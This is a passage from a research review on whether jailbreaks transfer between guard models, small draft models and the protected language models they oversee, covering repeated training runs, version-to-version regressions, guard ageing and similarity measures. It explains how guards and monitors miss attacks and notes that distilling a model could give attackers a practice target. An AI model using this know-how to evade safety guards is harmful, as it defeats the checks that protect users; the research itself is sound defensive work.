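An adaptive attacker would look for prompts that make the protected model comply but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, though they didn't test it. The automated search behind attacks like GCG adjusts a prompt token by token. Different models divide text into different tokens, so a search aimed at two models at once would be largely restricted to the tokens they share.

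The argument applies mainly to searches of that kind, because attacks in ordinary language don't depend on a shared set of tokens, whether a person or another model writes them. An attacker also may not need to target the draft model, because very small models fail to follow many complicated prompts anyway. MobiLlama-0.5B, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, obeyed 52.9% of plain harmful requests but only 2.3% of attacks based on human-written templates, 1.4% of multi-turn attacks and none of the AutoDAN attacks. The models that seemed to resist complicated attacks best also gave the answers that Wang and colleagues scored as least relevant to the harmful request.

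As a sensor, MobiLlama-0.5B would react to many of the plain requests that a large model is likely to refuse on its own, but it would miss nearly all of these more elaborate attacks. A somewhat larger draft model would probably detect more of them, because among the 59 small models, the larger ones complied with AutoDAN attacks more often (a correlation of 0.44). Such compliance is a weakness in an assistant but is required in a sensor. But the larger model would take more compute to run 20 times on every prompt.

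## Whether weaknesses persist across versions and training runs

Guards and draft models often come from an earlier generation than the model they serve, and testers usually know more about a model's previous version than about its current one. How far that knowledge still applies depends on what the developer changed in between. The developer may have:

- kept the same base model and given it new safety training
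- pretrained a new base model on similar data
- changed the design, for example by making the model larger or altering its architecture

A version number doesn't reveal which of these happened, and a new release may combine all three.

### The same data, trained again

Chang and colleagues asked whether repeating pretraining on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters. The models cover 25 data recipes, each a set of training texts with its own filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the order in which it reads the texts. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the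 order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's vulnerability profile was the share of its responses to each prompt that an automated judge did not count as refusals. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of models, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Reliable failures that carry over | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
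|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A reliable failure is a prompt that a model answers at least nine times in ten. The last column covers pairs of jailbreak templates where one works 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the other on the first model. It gives the chance that the order reverses on the second model.

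Two models from the same pretraining run break on nearly the same prompts. The correlation between two models' vulnerabilities is 0.173 lower when they come from different runs on the same data, and only another 0.032 lower when the data also differs. This order held for all 25 recipes. Results on 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to match a model to its sibling from the same run, out of 75 candidates, 98% of the time.

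Repeating a pretraining run exactly doesn't fully reproduce the model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, so the starting values and the order of the texts were identical. Small differences in how the chips carried out the arithmetic made such runs diverge from the first step. After safety training, models from the original and the repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. A developer who pretrains a model again can therefore expect a somewhat different set of weaknesses, even if nothing else has changed.

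The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the base model for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are very rough, and the recipe's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. So an old model may give a fair idea of its successor's overall failure rate if their data are similar, but be a less reliable guide to which prompts will break the successor.

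Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because some templates are strong, and some requests are easy, for nearly every model. Chang and colleagues could subtract both effects on 1,212 prompts, which widened the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs from 0.210 to 0.525. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, models from different runs must have correlated at no more than about 0.48 after the subtraction. Results on undisguised harmful requests carried over better than results on jailbreaks, correlating at 0.890 across runs in the recipe the team studied most closely.

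### Why the best attack changes when most weaknesses don't

In 67% of pairs of models from the same training run, the same jailbreak template worked best on both models. For pairs from different runs on the same data, the figure was 27%. The 27% isn't directly comparable to the correlation of 0.811, because they measure different things.

The correlation covers thousands of prompts, from ones that almost every model refuses to ones that almost every model answers. Agreement at the two ends keeps it high. Picking the best template means picking one winner out of 91, and the leading templates may be close together. Two exams whose marks correlate at 0.811 would mostly agree about which students are strong, but they could easily disagree about who came top. (Chance alone would produce a match about 1% of the time, so 27% is still a good deal of agreement.)

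The reversal rates in the table show how this happens. Suppose the best template leads four rivals by 10 to 20 points each, and each rival independently has a 25.3% chance of overtaking it on a model from another run. The template would stay ahead of all four 31% of the time, compared with about 91% on a sibling from the same run. The actual figure for siblings was only 67%, so many of the leads at the top were probably smaller than 10 points. Each template's score is also an average over just 5 to 24 prompts, so chance may affect the scores.

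A group of strong attacks carries over to other models much better than the single strongest attack does. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke one model most often and tried them on other models. A model from the same training run failed on them 99.4% as often as the first model did, a model from a different run 93.1% as often, and a model trained on different data 91.9% as often. A tester with results for an old version would do better to keep the few hundred prompts that broke it most often than to rely on the top one.

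Sampling probably explains much of why the figure for reliable failures is only 75.0% between siblings with almost identical profiles. A model with a 90% true chance of answering a prompt will answer at least 18 of 20 times in only about 68% of tests. Comparing 60.9% with 75.0% is therefore more useful, and it suggests that a new run loses roughly a fifth of the reliable failures that the test could have shown to persist.

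### How far the result reaches

The largest of these models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. On one data recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller sizes. The difference between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the difference would shrink further in larger models.

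The judge often overlooked refusals, but a check against human labels makes its errors less of a concern. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's. The sample is small, and the true difference on the human labels could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.29.

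The bigger limitation is that all 150 models had the same architecture and training procedure, so the results don't cover a change of design. They don't really cover new safety training either, because the siblings differed only in the order of their safety examples. Chang and colleagues tried a second set of safety data, and the difference between same-run and different-run pairs hardly changed (0.178 against 0.175), but the two models in each pair still shared the same safety data.

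The correlation of 0.984 therefore seems best treated as an upper limit for old and new versions on the same base model, since the correlation will presumably be lower if the developer has also changed the safety data. For the same reason, 0.811 is probably too high for a successor with a new pretraining run and new safety training.

### A guard that shares the protected model's base

If these results carried over to guards, a guard fine-tuned from the protected model's own base would predict that model's individual failures much better than a guard built on an earlier generation. The older guard would still tend to miss jailbreaks that are strong against all models, but it would be poor at predicting the protected model's idiosyncratic failures, where a particular combination of template and request breaks that model for no obvious reason.

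This is an inference, because Chang and colleagues tested models that refuse or comply with requests, not models that classify them. A guard and an assistant built on the same base also receive very different training, which could remove much of the similarity. For example, Karne's fine-tuning of Qwen3Guard changed which requests it missed far more than would be expected from reordering the training examples.

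Developers also generally pretrain each size of model separately, so a small guard and a large assistant with the same family name usually come from different pretraining runs, even if their data were the same. Chang and colleagues found that sharing data without sharing a run made very little difference (0.811 compared with 0.779).

When a guard shares a training run with the model it protects, the two are usually about the same size. For example, a developer might prompt a second copy of the protected model to act as a judge, or fine-tune its base model as a classifier. A developer can also make a small model by cutting down a large one, and the small model might inherit some of the original's weaknesses, but this hasn't been tested on any of the 150 models.

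An experiment to settle the question would take fairly little work, because the DataDecide base models are public and Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained versions with the judge's labels for each prompt. Someone could fine-tune a guard from each of the three base models in a recipe and check whether it misses jailbreaks that work on the safety-trained model from its own run more often than jailbreaks that work on the models from the other two runs.

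### Old attacks on new versions

Commercial developers don't just train a model again and leave its weaknesses to chance. They collect the attacks that worked on the last version and train the next one to resist them. OpenAI tested several generations on its fixed set of jailbreaks, with the production safeguards switched off. The refusal rates that it published for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra imply these attack success rates:

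| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Largest share of Sol's failures that Astra could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 1.8% | 2% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 5.3% | 7% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.0% | 8.5% | 21% |

The last column is Astra's rate divided by Sol's. If every attack that worked on Astra also worked on Sol, this is the share of successful attacks on Sol that also worked on Astra. Otherwise, the share is lower. In biology, therefore, at least 97% of the attacks that worked on Sol, the older model, failed on Astra.

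The previous update, from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, left almost all of these weaknesses in place, whereas the next update removed almost all of them. GPT-5.5 Thinking failed on 88.5% of the high-risk biology attacks and Sol on 94.2%, so at least 93% of the attacks that broke the first must also have broken the second. This overlap isn't evidence of a special similarity between the two models, because nearly all the attacks in that part of the set broke Sol.

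OpenAI attributes Astra's results to new training for robustness. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra wasn't simply recognising attacks from its training. But OpenAI also changed the mix of pretraining data, and the test can't separate the two causes. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the new generation, resisted 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, far more than the older Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

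Old attacks are a biased sample for judging a new model, because developers deliberately defend against them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression testing, in which staff rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the defences still cover them. For Astra with its safeguards on, these tests found no material regressions, and systematic variations on known attacks produced no working exploits. Searches for new techniques did find more jailbreaks, which replaying the old attacks alone would have missed, and OpenAI then acted on them.

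Testing by outsiders also suggests that fewer known jailbreaks work on newer models. 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks, runs its catalogue of known ones on every major release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be turned into rates. Huang and colleagues found a similar decline in newer models, which was clearest within a single model family.

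Results are less clear when attacks are written anew for each version. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, but had an attacker model write new prompts for each model. In one method, the attacker repeatedly revised its prompts in response to the target's answers, and in the other, it reworded the request once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

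| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated revision | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8, which agrees with Hall's counts, but Fable 5.1 lost that improvement. Some of the loss may be due to the test, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model. Fable 5 also returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. When empty responses are excluded, repeated revision worked 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than across all attempts.

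The gap for persuasion remained large, at 0.7% and 9.5%. A better attacker probably can't explain the whole gap, because under repeated revision the attack success rate for child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5% on the newer model. The gap also fits Anthropic's own finding about Fable 5.1 and legitimate-sounding framings, so the direction of the change is credible, though its size is uncertain.

The three models also failed on mostly different subjects. With the two methods combined, attacks about developing software exploits worked 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, and Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%.

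These differences matter in practice because Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's main offline monitor when it released Fable 5.1. Anyone predicting the newer model's weak subjects from the older one's would have worried about software exploits and probably overlooked manipulation. The comparison is limited, though, because Franco tested Opus 4.8 as an assistant and not as a monitor. Franco also reached the models through a hosted service, so the zeros may be due to Anthropic's separate cybersecurity safeguards rather than the Fable models themselves.

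### How guards age

A guard's miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the guard or the protected model, because attackers move on to new jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

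Regular retraining prevented nearly all of the decline. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on human labels did no better. Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. At a more lenient false-positive rate of 0.3%, it then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while one retrained on human labels caught 99.8%.

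The data probably make retraining look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users share and vote on them. Piet and colleagues sampled these templates day by day according to the votes. Each template therefore appears many times with different harmful requests, and a detector that has labelled it correctly once will probably recognise it again. The study also left out multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who adapted to the guard could make its performance decline much faster.

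A measured relationship between a guard's misses and the protected model's failures soon goes out of date, whether or not the guard is retrained. Without retraining, the guard misses attacks that it would have caught when the testers filled in their table. Weekly retraining keeps the overall miss rate low, but the table then describes a guard that is no longer in use.

Gradual retraining also does little against entirely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which were not in its training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that led to harmful answers. A guard's miss on an unfamiliar type of attack is therefore weak evidence about the protected model, because the guard misses most such attacks.

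They had more success with a method that detects jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model, Mistral-7B. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the jailbreak.

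Piet and colleagues also treat a small model's failure as a warning, but they add a control that the draft-model safeguard lacked. They chose ten requests that the small model consistently refuses without a jailbreak, so a harmful answer is good evidence that the jailbreak caused it. The method caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. But the small model, Mistral-7B, apparently also stood in for the protected model, so the test can't measure how often a jailbreak that works on a stronger model would also work on the small one.

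## Similarity between two models as a predictor of shared weaknesses

Two models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same attack prompts, but a guard rarely shares a run with the model it protects, and outsiders often can't find out whether it does. A measure of similarity between the two models might predict their shared weaknesses instead. If testers could estimate the overlap by comparing the models on harmless prompts, they wouldn't have to run thousands of attacks on every new pair.

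Researchers have looked for likeness in models' internal activity, in their mistakes and in the wording of their answers.

### Overlap in internal activity

Before a language model replies to a prompt, it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. Testers can compare two models by checking which prompts each model gives similar lists. They can't compare one model's lists directly with the other's, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things in each. For example, if one model gives similar lists to requests for a soup recipe and a stew recipe, testers can check whether the other model does too.

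Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied this idea to 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activity at the end of each prompt, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activity, its "nearest neighbours". The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

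similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in at least one

If two models' lists of 100 neighbours share 59 entries for every prompt, the two lists for a prompt contain 141 different neighbours, so the similarity is 59/141, or about 0.42. Unrelated lists would score about 0.005. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

The attacks applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. Each model responded ten times to each input, and a judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An input's strength on the source model was the average score of that model's responses. An input counted as breaking the target model if the highest score among the target's responses was at least 0.5.

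Angell and colleagues then calculated how well an input's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They used AUROC, the chance that a random input that breaks the target was stronger on the source than a random input that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

No highly similar pair of models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. High similarity is therefore a fairly good sign that one model's failures predict the other's, but low similarity doesn't show whether they do. Similarity and transfer were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group has only six models, and so only 15 distinct pairs.

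The dissimilar pairs that transferred well may only reflect the fact that some jailbreaks are strong against nearly everything, which AUROC doesn't correct for.

Similarity may also partly reflect shared ancestry. The 20 models include close relatives, such as the 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Gemma 1.1, which are presumably both similar and vulnerable to the same attacks. If most of the highly similar pairs were relatives, a tester could have predicted shared weaknesses nearly as well from the models' names.

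The analysis also averages the two directions of transfer for each pair, so it can't show whether a small model's failures predict a large model's as well as the large model's predict the small one's. This distinction is important when the small model is the guard.

A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks that have a model adopt a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit something the models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Some of the models probably couldn't decode the ciphers at all. So similarity on harmless prompts seems more likely to predict shared weaknesses to natural-language attacks than to ciphers.

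### Training one model to resemble another

To find out whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues increased it on purpose. They did this by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They ran it three times, always across families:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B

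Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, because further training can otherwise weaken a model's safety training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the 10,000 prompts used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the 52,000 used in training.

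Transfer also rose after distillation. Angell and colleagues took the inputs that were strong attacks on the student and measured how harmful the teacher's worst response to each one was. In all three pairs, and at every threshold for "strong", the inputs that broke the distilled student drew more harmful responses from the teacher than those that broke the original student. The teacher itself hadn't changed, so the student's failures had become a better guide to the teacher's. New attacks developed on the distilled students also worked better on the teachers than attacks developed on the original students.

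This is much better evidence of cause than the comparison of 380 pairings, because the models in each pair came from different families and only the training changed. It shows that training on a model's harmless answers can make a student share more of its weaknesses. It doesn't quite show that the overlap in neighbours is the reason, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues think the two differed because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

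Part of the result could also arise if distillation made a student harder to jailbreak. Only the more powerful jailbreaks would then still count as strong on it, and those would work better on any model. Testing the same inputs on a third, unrelated model would settle this. If transfer to that model rose just as much, the student would not have become more like its teacher in particular.

Distillation within a family, such as from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed the similarity between the two models. Angell and colleagues expected this, because developers often train the smaller models in a family on the same data as the larger ones, or on the larger ones' outputs. A developer whose small model already belongs to the protected model's family would therefore probably gain little from distillation.

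The gain could be useful for a small model from another family. Training the draft model in Cai and colleagues' safeguard on the protected model's harmless answers might make the draft model's failures better predict those of the protected model, though nobody tested this in these experiments. An outside attacker could use the same method, asking only harmless questions, to get a better model to practice attacks on.

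### Agreement in mistakes

Another approach ignores what happens inside the models and compares what they get wrong. The starting point is error consistency, which researchers devised in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It takes the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

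If the models' accuracies are a and b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, observed agreement is 82% and chance agreement is 74%. Error consistency is therefore 0.08/0.26, or 0.31, which is close to the phi of 0.33. Its ceiling is also similar to phi's. Because the two failure rates differ, error consistency would reach only 0.62 even if one model's weaknesses were fully nested within the other's.

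Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the measure to multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different options. It also ignores how confident each model was. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, keeps the same formula but changes both quantities in it:

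- Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
- Chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, and a and b are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. The division assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the n − 1 wrong options.

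Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with full confidence. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20. Error consistency is 0.52 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.58 if they choose the same wrong option as each other on all 20 of the questions they both miss, and 0.17 if they never do.

CAPA's refinement of error consistency matters less for a guard and a protected model, because each can be wrong in only one way. The guard can miss an attack, and the model can obey it. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is identical to error consistency when there are two possible labels and no probabilities. To calculate either measure on attacks, a tester must first fill in the four-cell table, which already shows how often the guard and the model fail together. Similarity would be a useful shortcut only if agreement on some other set of questions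 predicted agreement on attacks.

### Do abler models fail alike?

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. For example, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base models and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data.

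*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. It raises the possible explanation that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more capable models may rule out the implausible options and agree on the most plausible wrong one. CAPA would count that agreement as extra similarity, because its chance correction assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly. But Goel and colleagues found the same upward trend with plain error consistency, which ignores which wrong option a model chose, so plausible wrong answers can't fully explain the trend.

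*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting wrong answers more directly. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models in the study to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. This baseline is fairer, but the result still depends on which other models are in the study, the problem Jo and colleagues identified.

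Overlap in ordinary mistakes also varies considerably by task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations between their results of about 0.38 to 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is expected in forecasting, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

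I don't think the evidence yet shows that a guard will increasingly share the protected model's weaknesses as models improve.

The comparison used models of similar accuracy, whereas a guard is often much less capable than the model it protects. Even if two strong models make similar mistakes, a weak model and a strong one may not.

Exam mistakes and safety failures also have different causes. Developers all want their models to choose the same correct answers in an exam, but they disagree about what a model should refuse, and each trains against its own collection of attacks. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, models' general ability was only weakly related to their resistance to attacks. Attackers also search for inputs that make a particular model fail, whereas exam writers don't choose questions that way.

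Another experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to what a guard model does. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

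Here, similarity in how models answered questions predicted errors in how they judged answers. A guard's similarity to the protected model would need to predict errors across tasks in the same way. An output guard that resembles the protected model might also be too lenient towards its answers. But these judges were looking for factual errors, and a harmful answer can be accurate.

### Distance between answers

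Testers can also compare models through what they write, which requires no access to their internals. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They sent the same m prompts, called probes, to every model and embedded the answers. If xⱼ and yⱼ are two models' average embedded answers to probe j, the distance between the models is:

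distance = √( (‖x₁ − y₁‖² + … + ‖xₘ − yₘ‖²) / m )

The distance between two models is roughly the typical distance between their answers to the same probe. Helm and colleagues used these distances to place all the models in an eight-dimensional space, then predicted a new model's attack success rate from the rates of nearby models.

They tested this on 79 models, with 2,622 probes that were nearly all attacks. In each of 200 trials, they treated 50 models as known and predicted the rates of the other 29. With five probes, their best method was off by 10.8 percentage points on average. It combined the map, a count of how many probes the new model obeyed, and a standard statistical model of how hard each probe was. The statistical model alone was off by 12.5 points.

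The map helps most when there are very few probes. When Helm and colleagues combined the map with only the direct count, the count got 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with 50. At 50 probes, adding the map reduced the average error by only about 0.3 points, so anyone able to run that many attacks may as well use the direct count.

Harmless probes worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Apparently, the way a model generally answers gives some indication of how easy the model is to break. This makes it possible to roughly estimate a model's safety without sending it any harmful requests.

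Measured similarity between models also predicted how well a defence would transfer somewhat better than a shared provider did. Helm and colleagues optimised a simple defence on some models and applied it to others. A defence taken from the most similar model cut attack success by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for one taken from a model by the same provider. These figures use keyword matching to identify successful attacks. When a language model judged success instead, the gap shrank to less than a point (22.1 against 21.2).

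Models with identical weights can still differ in how well they resist attacks. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, and the success rate of attacks against it ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. A guard that is a second copy of the protected model has a very different system prompt, so its failure rate could also be very different.

All of this concerns overall rates, not individual inputs. Helm and colleagues' map could have perfectly predicted how often the detective-novel publisher's second guard and assistant each failed, even though the two never failed on the same question.

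### Attacks tuned to one guard

Some attacks hardly transfer even between models that do the same job. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied four guards that screen images along with text. They altered harmless images so that a guard would wrongly flag them. The images worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were tuned on, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three.

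Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers. An alteration tuned to one encoder has little effect on another. The four guards had agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered images, flagging at most 0.4% of them, so agreement on ordinary inputs did not predict a shared weakness.

The apparent conflict with Angell and colleagues' results involves very different kinds of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that text attacks transfer because every language model receives the same text, while each image model converts pictures into its own internal numbers. On this view, an image attack works on a second model only if the two models' internal numbers correspond. An earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), tested the idea on eight language models and found that attacks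 that altered a model's internal numbers directly, instead of its text, failed to transfer.

So the image result is probably weak evidence about jailbreaks in plain text. It also concerns false alarms rather than misses, and a guard that is easily fooled into one kind of error could be hard to fool into the other. But it shows that when an attacker has tuned an input to one guard's internals, that guard's mistake may be no evidence about how another model will behave.

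### A classifier compared with a chat model

None of these studies measured the similarity between a guard trained as a classifier and a chat model, then checked whether it predicted shared failures. The three measures are not equally suited to that comparison:

| Measure | What testers need | Use with a classifier guard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of neighbours | Internal activity of both models on harmless prompts | Possible, though fine-tuning may have changed the guard's activity |
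| CAPA or error consistency | Both models' results on the same inputs | Possible, but on attacks it requires the results that testers hoped to predict |
| Distance between answers | Written answers from both models | Poor, because the guard writes only a label |

Overlap of neighbours is the most promising measure, but a guard could score low on it and still have kept the weaknesses of its base model. A guard usually receives a prompt inside a template that lists hazard categories, and a chat model doesn't, so some of the difference in their activity would come from the template. Fine-tuning may also have taught the guard to ignore most differences between harmless prompts, since they all get the same label.

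Fine-tuning may leave much of the base model intact, since two guards sometimes answered prompts instead of labelling them. Young suggests that guards trained from scratch as classifiers might be less prone to this. If jailbreaks exploit how related models represent text, as Angell and colleagues believe, a guard built on a base similar to the protected model could have the same flaw. They recommend relying more on external classifiers. These would work best if they represented text differently from the model they protect.

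A first test could use existing models. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Angell and colleagues have run their 10,329 inputs on the chat versions of both Llama models and on Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. Researchers could run the same inputs through the two guards, measure each guard's similarity to every chat model, and check whether a guard's misses best predict the failures of the models it most resembles. The comparison would have to account for each jailbreak's general strength.

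## Why a guard that predicts well adds less protection

If a guard shares the protected model's weaknesses, its misses predict the model's failures well. But the guard won't stop the attacks that exploit those shared weaknesses.

### How overlap reduces protection

An attack on a guarded system does harm only if the guard misses it and the protected model obeys it. If the guard misses a share p of attacks and the model obeys a share q, the share that defeats both is

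joint failure rate = pq + phi × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the two models' failures were unrelated, the share of attacks getting past both would be pq, and correlation between their errors adds to that share. In the example of 1,000 attacks, where the guard misses 20% and the model obeys 10%, pq is 2%, or 20 attacks. The square root is 0.12, so each rise of 0.1 in phi lets another 12 attacks through.

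| Failures | Phi | Attacks that defeat both | Harmful answers the guard prevents | Model obeys, if guard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Partly shared | 0.33 | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| Nested | 0.67 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

With nested weaknesses, the guard blocks 800 attacks and prevents no harm at all, because the model would have refused every one of them.

The joint failure rate is at most the lower of the two separate rates and at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. In the example, it must be between 0% and 10%.

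The trade-off between prediction and protection holds only while the failure rates stay fixed. If a guard misses 1% of attacks, at most 10 in 1,000 succeed, even if the model complies with all ten. That is fewer than the 20 that succeed when a guard misses 20% and its failures are unrelated to the model's. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than in previous models to catch more harmful requests, accepting more false positives.

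Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model that was excellent at blocking one kind of attack but very poor at predicting which attacks would succeed against the model it protected. They ran 800 attack prompts on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with and without the guard. Without it, Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 588 prompts (73.5%). The guard missed only 14 prompts, and Vicuna gave harmful answers to 11 of those (about 79%), roughly as many as chance would produce. The guard therefore prevented 98% of the harmful answers.

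### The argument for layers

Developers usually justify a guard as an extra layer of protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if layers fail independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of attacks that get through. Three such layers that each miss 10% would let through one attack in 1,000. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

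The argument needs three premises:

- Each layer stops some attacks that the others would let through.
- The layers' failures are unrelated.
- Attackers don't search for attacks that defeat every layer.

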